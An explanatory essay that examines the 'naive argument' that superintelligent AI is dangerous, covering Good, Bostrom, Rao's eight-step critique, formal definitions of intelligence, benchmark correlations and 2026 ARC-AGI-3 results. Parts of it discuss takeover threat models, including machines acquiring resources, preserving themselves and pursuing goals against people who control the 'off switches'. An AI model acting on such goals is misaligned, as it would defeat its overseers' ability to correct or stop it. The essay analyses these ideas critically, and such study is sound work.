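# Is a machine dangerous because it is intelligent? The naive argument and the charge that it confuses its terms

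## The naive argument, step by step

The naive argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that a machine far more intelligent than people would be especially dangerous to them for that reason alone. Its first premise is that engineers will one day build a machine far more intelligent than any human being. Its second is that intelligence brings power over whatever has less of it, as people have power over other animals. The conclusion is that such a machine would endanger humanity in a way that bridges, reactors and other technologies do not.

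The argument is naive because its three sentences leave out what the machine would try to do, what equipment it could use, and who would be running it. Many people who worry about AI give fuller arguments, but the public mostly meets this short form. Kelly (2017), a technology writer who calls superhuman AI a myth, reported in *The AI Cargo Cult* that the people at his lectures on the subject most often ask whether AIs will one day be "so much smarter than us that they will take" every job and resource, and leave humanity extinct. The question goes from "smarter" to "take" without explaining how one leads to the other, and most of what critics dispute is that missing step.

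A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and it can answer a question by predicting the answer piece by piece. Training produces such a program by using an algorithm to adjust a very large set of internal numbers, called parameters, until the output scores well on many examples or tasks. An agent is a system that chooses actions for their expected effects on the world and adjusts them when obstacles appear, such as a delivery robot that looks for another route when it meets a shut door. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A superintelligence is a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas, a definition that *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a less demanding standard. *Making AI Inevitable*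 (Fisher and Severini, 2025) uses the term for AI that can match or surpass people across a range of tasks.

### Good's machine, Bostrom's gorillas

The best-known precursor of the argument is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that such a machine could design even better ones. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, which would leave human intelligence far behind and mean that people never needed to invent anything again.

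Good wrote this in hope, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. He acknowledges danger only in a proviso, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". On this account, the machine's intelligence does not determine whether it is docile. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, quoted the passage with its proviso in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay that did much to spread the idea. The naive argument is roughly Good's reasoning with the proviso replaced by the assumption that the machine will not be docile.

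The most familiar illustration of the fear comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and the fate of people could come to depend in the same way on a superintelligent machine. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a popular introduction loosely adapted from Bostrom's book, makes the same point with lions, which people keep in zoos even though lions are bigger, stronger and faster.

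Both pictures are persuasive, but both involve more than a difference in intelligence. People wanted the gorillas' land, and they had the tools, numbers and generations to take it. Applying the comparison to a machine assumes that the machine would also want something people have and be able to get it. Bostrom knew this and, as Brundage reports, added two claims about goals in his book. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The second is that agents with very different final goals would still have reason to preserve themselves and acquire resources. The argument would be naive if it relied on the gorillas alone, but with these claims added it is not, whatever else may be wrong with it.

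### Rao on pseudo-traits

The fullest reconstruction of the naive argument comes from Venkatesh Rao, a technology writer who thinks it worthless. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, a newsletter essay of August 2022, he shares the ordinary fears about AI, the kind that people have about bridges and chemical plants. He rejects the belief that AI is also dangerous in a way that no other technology is, and compares this special fear to the fear of ghosts or of hell. The systems he had in mind were GPT-3, a language model, and DALL-E 2, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions. Both responded to requests and then stopped, so some of his remarks about "current" AI are a poor guide to later systems.

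Rao begins by listing five terms that he calls pseudo-traits: "sentience", "consciousness", "intentionality", "self-awareness" and "general intelligence". He means mental terms that people use too loosely to say anything definite. He calls such talk "philosophical nonsense", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle and intends more as a technical verdict than as an insult. For example, "Water is triangular" is grammatical and easy to follow until someone asks what it would be like for water to be triangular.

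He thinks the five terms point to something real, much as "dark matter" points to something physicists don't yet understand. He also accepts that careful philosophers can do good work with them, such as Ned Block on consciousness and Michael Bratman on intention. In his view, they succeed by using the words in narrower senses than people do in the popular debate. If Block can talk sensibly about consciousness, the problem is how people use the word, and a more careful speaker might fix it.

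Rao thinks people build a mistake on this vocabulary, which he calls hyperanthropomorphic projection. In ordinary anthropomorphism, people attribute human traits to a thing. In the "hyper" version, they attribute enlarged human traits to a machine, starting from traits they understand poorly even in themselves. Somebody who can think two moves ahead in a game imagines thinking thirty moves ahead and calls the result superintelligence. The enlargement makes the error harder to catch. Someone who wrongly thinks a dog is ashamed can compare it with ashamed people, but nobody has an example of a superhuman intention to compare with the machine.

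### The eight steps

Rao condenses the naive argument into eight steps under the heading "The Naive Case for Fear". He suspects that sincere believers go through these steps without noticing, but he quotes no author who sets them out in this form, so they are best read as his diagnosis of how believers reason. The steps differ in kind, and each depends on something different being true.

1. Experience anchors words such as "intelligence". By experience Rao means that there is something it is like to be the system, a formula he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel and shortens to "SIILTBness". This is a move in definition. The word "intelligence" has a proper use, on this view, only for things that have experience, and so the step holds only if no useful sense of the word applies to anything else. Good's definition is an awkward case for Rao, because it mentions nothing but performance.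 The step is also Rao's own premise. The people he is criticising need not believe it, and many of them do not.

2. People who fear AI skip the question of experience and go straight to intelligence. This is an omission, and whether it is a fault depends entirely on Rao's definition. An engineer who asks how much a crane can lift has not skipped the question of what it is like to be the crane. In the LessWrong discussion of *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, on a forum where many participants hold the fears that Rao attacks, one reader complained that experience has very little to do with those fears as people there describe them. Another, Steven Byrnes, guessed with low confidence at what Rao meant: that a system without experience could not act effectively in the world. That would turn the point from one about words into a prediction about machines, and a prediction can fail.

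3. They extend a trend in something measurable, such as the number of moves a game program looks ahead or the number of parameters in a model. The move is extrapolation. It requires the trend to continue and the measured quantity to go on mattering as it grows. Fisher and Severini describe an early case that went badly: the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, extended his law of acceleration to thought itself, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Against that, the *Superintelligence FAQ* cites the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, where people who called the projected figures absurd turned out to be wrong. Extrapolation has no general record that would settle a new case.

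4. They read the trait back off the measure, so that a program that looks twice as many moves ahead counts as twice as intelligent. This looks like measurement but is a second act of definition, since someone has to decide that the part stands for the whole. It holds only if intelligence is a quantity that rises with the measure at a known rate. The *Superintelligence FAQ* shows how much hangs on the rate. On a made-up scale that puts the average human at 100 and Einstein at 200, computers that gain two points a year need fifty years to cross the gap. Put the average human at 98 and Einstein at 100, and they need one. The *FAQ* warns its readers that real IQ does not work this way, and it defends the compressed scale on evolutionary grounds. Still, the machines in the two stories improve at the same rate, and only the ruler differs.

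5. They move sideways, and infer that sentience and the other pseudo-traits are rising along with intelligence. This is inference from one trait to another. It would be sound if the traits had a common cause in machines, or at least went together there as they may in animals. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person, and nobody takes this as a sign that it feels more than a person does. For the naive argument, the trait that matters most here is intention. If intentions grow of their own accord as intelligence grows, nobody has to explain where the machine's goals come from, and the largest gap in the argument closes without anyone having argued for it.

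6. They quietly put experience back, and give the whole bundle a name: "AGI" or "superintelligence". Here they attribute a mind. A noun makes a collection of test scores sound like an individual with a point of view, and the step holds only if the abilities do belong to one system that has such a point of view. People make attributions of this kind on thin evidence. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) recalls ELIZA, a program of the 1960s that worked by simple pattern-matching and whose users nevertheless credited it with understanding and empathy. ELIZA is a reason to distrust the impression of a mind, though it cannot show that every such impression is false. Nor does the name force the attribution on anyone. *Responding to Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, a reply to Rao, adopts the AI researcher Richard Ngo's definition of AGI, which requires an artificial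 agent to match or outdo people at many kinds of mental work, for instance running a company or writing software. Experience does not come into it.

7. They argue about how the imagined entity would behave, given its super-traits. Rao's caricature has it holding "superintentions", indifferent or hostile to human ones, and pursuing them with "supercapability". This is prediction of conduct from character. It works with people, whose characters are fairly stable and whose aims other people roughly share. For a machine, the traits would have to be coherent enough to yield predictions, and somebody would have to know which intentions it had. A forecaster could instead predict behaviour from the way developers trained a system and from what it did in tests. That forecast might also be wrong, but no super-trait would appear in it.

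8. They conclude that the behaviour amounts to a unique class of threat, which calls for a special remedy named "alignment". Rao contrasts this with aligning a car's wheels with its steering, where nobody finds anything mysterious. The move is classification. It requires a hazard that testing, standards, redundancy and learning from failures cannot manage, and the size of the harm does not by itself establish that. Rao counts nuclear weapons among the normal risks while granting that they could end the world. The classification could also be right even if every earlier step were worthless. *Responding to Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* defends it without any appeal to minds, on the ground that a first failure might be so widespread that nobody would get a second attempt.

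The steps in the list therefore depend on each other less than the numbering suggests. Someone who believes AI is dangerous could reject the idea that machine sentience is on the rise, refuse to attribute experience to anything, and still predict dangerous behaviour from tests. One commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum's link to *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, for example, argues that a powerful enough search for ways to reach a target would be dangerous even if the search experienced nothing. Refuting one of Rao's steps removes one argument for the conclusion, but there may be others.

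### Three charges

Rao's essay contains three charges against the naive argument: that its words are meaningless, that they change meaning between premise and conclusion, and that they are clear but the conclusion does not follow. Rao and other critics do not separate these charges, but a believer would have to answer each one differently.

The charge of meaninglessness is the most sweeping. If "superintelligent machine" is like Douglas Adams's superintelligent shade of the colour blue, a joke that Rao borrows, then the premises of the naive argument are neither true nor false, and they give no grounds for fear or reassurance. A critic who stops at this charge cannot call the danger unlikely, because a meaningless sentence has no probability. Rao sees the difficulty and constructs a version that he regards as well-posed, in which the machine has a body, a location and experience of the world.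 He rates the chance of getting there as about equal to the chance of discovering that ghosts are real, an estimate that needs evidence like any other.

A believer can answer the charge of meaninglessness by giving a testable definition. This looks hard for some of Rao's five terms. He mocks the idea that GPT-3 might be sentient at level 0.8 and reach 100 with more hardware, and it is difficult to say how anyone would measure sentience on such a scale. "Intelligence" is easier to test. Ngo's definition is vague about borderline cases, but people could tell whether a machine can run a company.

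Rao charges that the argument shifts between meanings of words such as "intention". A thermostat set to 68°F can be said to intend a temperature, and he accepts this use as simple and coherent. He objects that people also apply the word to imaginary machines that turn everything into paperclips, and to godlike intelligences whose aims no human could grasp. He calls this a motte-and-bailey, in which a speaker retreats to a modest claim when attacked and returns to the bold one afterward. The charge requires the word to have a clear meaning in at least one use, so Rao has to hold that "intention" is clear for the thermostat and empty for the god. That is a narrower claim than his opening pages suggest. The remedy is to use one sense of the word throughout and see whether the argument still works.

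Brundage cites two critics who accept Bostrom's terms but doubt the argument he builds with them. The economist Robin Hanson takes "intelligence" to mean being better at many mental tasks because of many good mental modules. On that account there is no one place to improve it, and Hanson cannot see how a single project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that machines might be limited by exponentially growing complexity, as human intelligence may be too. Bengio's objection bears on whether the machine in the first sentence of the argument will ever exist, while Hanson's concerns only whether one project could get far ahead of all the others.

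The same kind of objection applies to a later step, even if we grant that the machine exists. Suppose "intelligence" means the ability to achieve a wide range of set goals in a wide range of situations. This definition is clear enough to work with, and it leaves open which goals the machine has. Brundage illustrates Bostrom's view with an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose one final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. The agent might never trouble anyone, or it might object to people who mow the lawn. Its intelligence alone does not determine which, so the argument needs further premises to get from "far more intelligent than we are" to "dangerous to us". Of the three charges, this one damages the naive argument most, but it is also the easiest to answer constructively, because a defender of the argument can look for the missing premises.

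Defining the terms will not end the dispute. Fisher and Severini studied a neighbouring question, whether AGI would transform society at all, and found that the two sides differ more over metaphors and assumptions about history than over technical facts. Such differences can survive careful definitions. But clear terms at least make it possible to see the four places where the argument needs support. Intelligence has to be something that can grow far beyond the human level. The machine has to have experience, or be able to be dangerous without it. It has to have goals that conflict with what people want. And it has to have the power to act on those goals in a world where people own the factories, the networks and the off switches.

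## Intelligence: what the word measures and whether it can be scaled up

The naive argument requires that a machine could have far more intelligence than any person. This requires at least a way to rank intelligence, and talk of machines becoming twice or a thousand times as intelligent also requires a unit. The debate relies mostly on three definitions. Bostrom's compares machines with people area by area. A formula by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gives every possible agent a single number. The third defines intelligence as efficient search and starts from how unlikely a good result would have been by chance.

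### Better at nearly everything

Bostrom defines superintelligence but not intelligence itself. Nobody needs a common scale to check whether a machine far outdoes people in nearly all areas. Suppose there were only three areas: mathematics, persuasion and planning. A machine that beat the best person in each would come out ahead however anyone weighted them. If it won at two and lost at the third, the verdict would depend on the weights. The word "nearly" leaves a little of this problem in the definition, because it allows a machine to lose in some areas.

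Bostrom's definition lets us rank a machine above people in intelligence but not measure how far above them it is. A planning test could show how many points a machine leads people by, but those points could not be combined with points from a persuasion test to give an amount of general intelligence. The definition is therefore enough to state the premise that engineers will one day build a machine that meets it, but not to plot a curve of intelligence rising year by year.

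### One number for every agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to supply the missing scale. They went through definitions that psychologists had proposed and kept what recurred: somebody acts in some surroundings, pursues goals there, and has to cope with situations that nobody could fully foresee. They boiled this down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned the phrase into a formula:

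$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The letter π stands for the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The letter μ stands for an environment, which returns observations and rewards. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins and the player guesses the number of heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the winnings are the reward. V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. The total reward may never exceed 1. E is the set of all environments that obey this limit and that a computer program could describe.

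K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long irregular string usually has no description much shorter than itself. The weight 2^(−K) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments get most of the weight. Σ adds up the weighted rewards over all environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

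As a toy example, suppose there are only three environments, a coin game, a maze and chess, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

| System | Coin game (1/2) | Maze (1/4) | Chess (1/8) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-guesser | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Maze-solver | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Chess program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |

The coin-guesser and the maze-solver get the same score but have no ability in common. The chess program, which is perfect at the most complex of the three tasks, gets half as much as either. Legg and Hutter accept this sort of result for a real machine. They say IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence because it only plays chess. They rank it below a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward and usually repeats the best one. That learner would be hopeless at chess, but it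 could earn a little reward in many environments.

Legg and Hutter's measure depends on its weights, which they defend with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. Legg and Hutter argue that since intelligent people reason this way, a measure of intelligence should reward agents for doing so. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a ground for their formula. One can share that doubt and still think that simple explanations should be tried first. It doesn't follow that performance in a simple world should count for more than performance in a complicated one, and people would meet a dangerous machine in a complicated world.

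The weights also depend on the programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable languages. But a one-bit change in K doubles or halves an environment's weight. If a different language described the maze in 1 bit and the coin game in 2, the maze-solver would score 0.5 and the coin-guesser 0.125, even though neither's abilities had changed.

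Intelligence as the formula defines it cannot keep doubling, because the score has a maximum. In the toy version, no agent can score more than 0.875, the sum of the three weights. In the full version, the top score belongs to AIXI, an imaginary agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward and that no computer could run. Nobody knows how far below the maximum humans score, because no program can calculate K in general, and so the formula defines intelligence without providing a test for it. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, would score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

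### Search, counted in bits

One view treats intelligence as search and measures it by results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, describes such a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He ranks the possible outcomes by what the system is trying to get, counts those at least as good as the one it reached, and divides that count by the total. A smaller fraction means the system has achieved more. The score in bits is the number of times the full set of outcomes must be halved to reach that fraction.

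If a delivery robot finds the fastest of 1,024 possible routes, it gets a result that a random choice would get once in 1,024 tries. Ten yes-or-no choices, each ruling out half of the remaining routes, would narrow 1,024 routes to one, so the result took 10 bits of selection. If there were 4,096 routes and four tied for fastest, it would still take 10 bits, because the odds of picking one of the four at random are the same. A one-in-a-million result takes 19.9 bits by the arithmetic in *How to measure optimisation power*, a later post that also discusses what counts as a random try. Bits don't measure benefit. Going from 10 bits to 20 makes the result about a thousand times less likely by chance, but the parcel may arrive only a minute sooner.

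Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* soon raised counterexamples to its measure. One pointed out that a fool who learns the password to a huge abandoned bank account can bring about outcomes that Einstein cannot, yet nobody would call the fool more intelligent. Another compared two tasks that each require a string of ten million ones and zeros. In the first, every digit must match its neighbours. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can produce either string. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, though the task seems much harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because people spot the pattern at once, and that it would be harder than the second for someone trying strings blindly.

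He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as raw bits alone. A program that finds the best of 1,024 routes by trying them all and one that finds it in thirty tries both achieve 10 bits, and they differ only in efficiency. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes a definition by the AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum that likewise requires the system to find its solution rapidly. The "cross-domain" requirement excludes Deep Blue, but it also makes weights necessary again, because someone has to decide how much a bit of optimization in chess counts relative to a bit in cooking.

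### The bus timetable

Rao thinks no such repair can justify inferring a general trait from a measurable skill. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. "Moves ahead" is a clear quantity in Go, which is a closed world where the rules cover everything that can happen and the program's picture of the board leaves nothing out. Rao objects when people take the growth of this quantity as evidence that "superintelligence" makes sense outside the game. By that standard, he writes, a printed bus timetable arguably thinks 1,000 moves ahead before its moves begin to repeat, and is "smarter" than anyone who cannot memorise it.

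One reader replied with the example of a road closure. When workmen shut a street on Monday, the timetable still lists the 8.15 at a stop that no bus can reach, because it cannot respond to new information. Even a dispatcher who can think only two or three moves ahead will send the bus another way.

The reply is good, and the definitions explain why. In Legg and Hutter's terms, the timetable gives the same output whatever it observes, so it does well only in the town the planner had in mind. In terms of search, the planner did the selecting and the paper stores the result. Legg and Hutter discuss a similar case, a library, and conclude that knowledge counts towards a system's intelligence only if the system can use it. They also say that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until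 people reprogrammed it. Deep Blue does look many moves ahead, but it is somewhat like the timetable because it works only under the rules its programmers had in mind.

Rao can accept all of this and keep his point. The reply keeps the word "intelligence" by applying it to adaptation instead of foresight, which amounts to conceding that the number of moves ahead was the wrong thing to extrapolate. In the same essay, he complains that people imagine turning up a "generality" knob without first showing that general intelligence is a coherent extension of the simple kind found in an arithmetic chip. The toy example partly supports him, because it shows that one number can stay the same while the abilities behind it change completely. A machine could still be general, but showing this would require testing it on many unfamiliar tasks, and the word "general" would then summarise the results.

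### Many dimensions, or one clock

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his site The Technium, Kelly denies that intelligence is one dimension and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale, but nobody has a measure for doing so. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, and a pocket calculator excels at arithmetic. Kelly suggests that minds differ in several ways, as music differs in pitch and tempo as well as loudness, and that Bostrom's graph, with small animals at one end and geniuses at the other, plots only one of them.

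Kelly's point that intelligence has many dimensions is persuasive against the graph. It is much weaker against Bostrom's definition, because a machine that beat people on every dimension would be smarter than them however many dimensions there were. To exclude such a machine, Kelly also claims that an all-purpose mind can never do everything as well as specialised ones, for the same reason that a Swiss army knife is a poor saw. That is a prediction about engineering, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is not meaningless after all. The prediction is also a weaker obstacle than it looks, because the machine has to beat only people, who are all-purpose minds too, rather than every specialised tool.

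He also asks why human intelligence should not already be at the limit, given that no other physical quantity is infinite. But his own examples, the calculator and the squirrel, show that on some dimensions the limit is well above the human level. A limit surely exists, and AIXI's score is one in theory, but we can't infer from this how close people are to it.

Rao proposes measuring time instead of minds. He suggests thinking of AI as "artificial time", experience that a machine stores and a person can draw on. Magnus Carlsen, who became world chess champion in 2013, grew up practising against chess programs. Rao therefore puts his age as a player at about 200 years, and says whoever unseats him will be 2,000. A program that plays itself can accumulate decades of games in a week, and Rao calls this accelerated past "superhistory". He admits that he made up Carlsen's age for effect, and in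 *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* he allows that the time model may be its own kind of nonsense.

Everyone understands years as a unit, but they measure what goes into a system, and its usefulness depends on what it learns from that. A warehouse holding a thousand years of bus records would be very old by this measure, but it could not reroute a bus. Rao sees the same gap between experience and learning in people, who may live one year's worth of experience twenty times over, so he discounts repetition. He then needs a way to decide which experience counts, which brings back the problem of weights.

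The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up, from fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems. Superhistory is a theory of crystallised intelligence. If it fully explained machine intelligence, machines would do well at tasks where they could draw on their training and badly at tasks unlike anything in it.

### How far test scores rise together

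Developers test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. If Kelly's picture held for these models, their order on one benchmark would be a poor guide to their order on another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

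Because of this agreement, Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. It estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one of them, and a model earns a higher value by doing well on harder ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a study from late 2025, applied principal component analysis to an earlier set of 39 benchmarks. This method finds the weighted mixture of scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. The best mixture accounted for about half of it, and all the benchmarks that counted heavily in the mixture, from graduate-level science questions to computer programming, had weights of the same sign.

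There was also a second, weaker pattern. Some models did unusually well at tasks that involve operating a computer over many steps, and unusually badly at vision and very hard mathematics. A colleague of the researcher said this described Claude, Anthropic's model family. The five models that fit the pattern best were all Claude models, and the five that fit it least all came from Anthropic's rival OpenAI.

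These figures probably overstate the common factor. Epoch AI filled gaps in its table by estimating missing scores from similar models, which may make the models' performance look more consistent than it is. It also warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, in a mixed group of toddlers and adults, one factor would explain most of the variation in vocabulary, sprinting speed and shoe size, because adults are older and bigger. Comparing only models released within the same few months would be a harder test of generality.

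### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

Epoch proposed a better check, which is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual, make sure that developers have not trained on it, and see whether strong models also do well on it. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes close to this. It consists of small puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, designed it to test fluid intelligence. At the launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

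Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly after March, when the large gap between what the models had learned and what they could work out afresh seemed to support the view that they only reproduce what they have learned. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, against 0.43% for the model before it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model. Most of the gap had closed on this test within six months.

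The scoring squares efficiency, so a moderate improvement can produce a steep rise in the score. If a person needs 10 actions for a level, a model that needs 100 gets 1% for that level, and a model that needs 50 gets 4%. Squaring doesn't account for all of this rise, though, because Opus 5 also solved five games that no model had solved before.

The scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's usual harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material once space ran short, its score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. (OpenAI says the score tripled, so it must be using another baseline.) In one game, no leading model on the official list had got past the first level,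 but Sol solved all six with the new settings, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Chollet accepted such settings because OpenAI had not developed them for the test and offered them to every customer.

He does not accept harnesses that people build for the benchmark, and an experiment from the launch shows why. With a hand-made harness, Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the builders knew and 0% on one that they didn't. The builders had done the search and written down the result, much as the bus planner had. The difference is less stark for GPT-6 Astra, whose score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize used an adapter with OpenAI's own memory features. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave both figures on 28 October. It also noted that OpenAI had published no result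 for Astra on GDPval, a test built from paid professional work. Success at unfamiliar games does not show how well Astra would do on that test.

Other evidence from the summer suggests that some of the progress was confined to particular tasks. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter commentary, Alberto wondered how a model that could take on open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős failed at games most people can win. The harness turned out to be part of the reason. Opus 5's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, are stronger evidence. The model improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 where a game combined its rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same type, though his test cannot identify what Anthropic used. Anthropic developed Opus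 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public.

### What a common factor leaves open

Because the scores share a common factor, a model that does well on some of these tests will probably do well on others. That is enough to reject the strongest form of Kelly's view, that no useful ranking is possible. It does not explain what produces the pattern. Psychologists have argued for a century about the same question in people. Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a single general ability. His opponents accept the correlations but attribute them to many separate abilities that overlap or strengthen one another.

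Epoch's study describes two possible worlds for machines. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs how well a model does at everything, so a developer who raises it improves every skill at once. In the "contingent" one, the skills are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The author takes Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, and thinks the heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. The Witness result also supports the contingent world.

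In the deep world, where all abilities improve together, a company that trained a model only to write better software might find that it had also become better at deception or at designing weapons. In the contingent world, such abilities would mostly appear where somebody had paid to develop them or something close to them. Even there, a developer with enough money could keep adding skills until a machine outdid people at nearly everything. That machine would meet Bostrom's definition, which does not require the skills to have one source.

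A common factor also has no natural unit. Epoch describes a value on its index as an abstract number until someone converts it into expected scores on particular tests. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This undercuts any claim that machine intelligence is growing exponentially, and equally Kelly's claim in 2017 that it was not, because the shape of the curve depends on the scale, as it did with the two scales for Einstein. Forecasts of particular abilities, such as whether a model will be able to finish a week's programming without help, are easier to defend.

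## Experience: whether a dangerous machine needs an inner life

A machine could outdo people at nearly everything, and tests of ability would not show whether it experienced anything. Rao thinks the possibility that it experiences nothing ruins the naive argument, because only something that has experiences can be intelligent. Many of the people he criticises think this makes no difference, because they worry about what a machine would do and expect it to do the same things whether or not it feels anything.

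### Nagel's bat and Block's distinction

Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) introduced the formula that Rao borrows for experience, that there is something it is like to be a creature. Nagel meant what it is like for the creature itself. He chose bats because few people doubt that mammals have experience, yet most bats navigate by sonar, a sense that people lack. Someone who imagines having webbed arms and catching insects in their mouth at dusk learns only what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does.

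Nagel thought we can talk meaningfully about a bat's experience despite this failure of imagination. Martians might be unable to conceive of human experience, but they would be wrong to conclude that people have none. Nagel accepted that conscious states cause people to act, but he doubted that having experience at all implies anything about how an organism behaves. He allowed that robots could act like people and experience nothing.

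Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, calls consciousness a "mongrel concept" and distinguishes two things the word refers to. Phenomenal consciousness is experience in Nagel's sense, and access consciousness is the availability of information for use. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* discusses a definition on which a state is access conscious if its content is ready to serve as a premise in reasoning and to guide action and speech rationally. The throb of a toothache is an example of phenomenal consciousness, while knowing that the tooth hurts, and therefore ringing the dentist, involves access consciousness. A car's computer that uses the fuel level to plan a route past a petrol station and to warn the driver has at least a crude form of access, and we need not suppose that the car feels anything.

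Block's main example is blindsight. Some people with damage to the brain's visual area report seeing nothing in part of their field of view, but when pressed to guess what is there, they guess better than chance. They do not use the information unprompted, so a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. The patient lacks both the experience and the access, so Block argues that the loss of access alone could explain the failure, and that the example does not show that the rest of us need experience to reach for the glass.

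We can't conclude that a machine would need experiences to plan well just because every skilled planner anyone had met before computers was a living creature that presumably had them.

### From a subject to a body

Rao starts with a claim about words, that intelligence must belong to a subject of experience, just as hunger must be somebody's hunger. He then asks how anything becomes such a subject, and looks to children for the answer. The psychologist William James described an infant's mind as a "blooming, buzzing confusion". In time the child learns to tell itself from everything else, to expect objects to persist, and to recognise other minds.

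Rao thinks this happens because a real world lies behind the confusion and gives it structure. A child can handle what is within reach. Things further off change their appearance in predictable ways as the child moves, and the moon hardly changes at all. Rao calls such input "worldlike" and names two properties that would help a machine receive it. A situated machine occupies a particular place and has a boundary between itself and its surroundings. An embodied machine consists of matter that it cares about, and perhaps tries to protect or enlarge. A robot could have both properties.

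He argues that the internet offers nothing similar, only a junk-heap of recorded sensations and strings of text that isn't about anything in the way a child's field of view is about the room. The order of its training data might give a model some experience of time, but none of distance, materials or a body. He concludes that there is nothing it is like to be GPT-3, and that a superintelligent version of such a model is an incoherent idea. At most, he grants it a dreamlike experience. Such a model might still be dangerous, but he compares the danger to that of a psychotic stranger with a brick.

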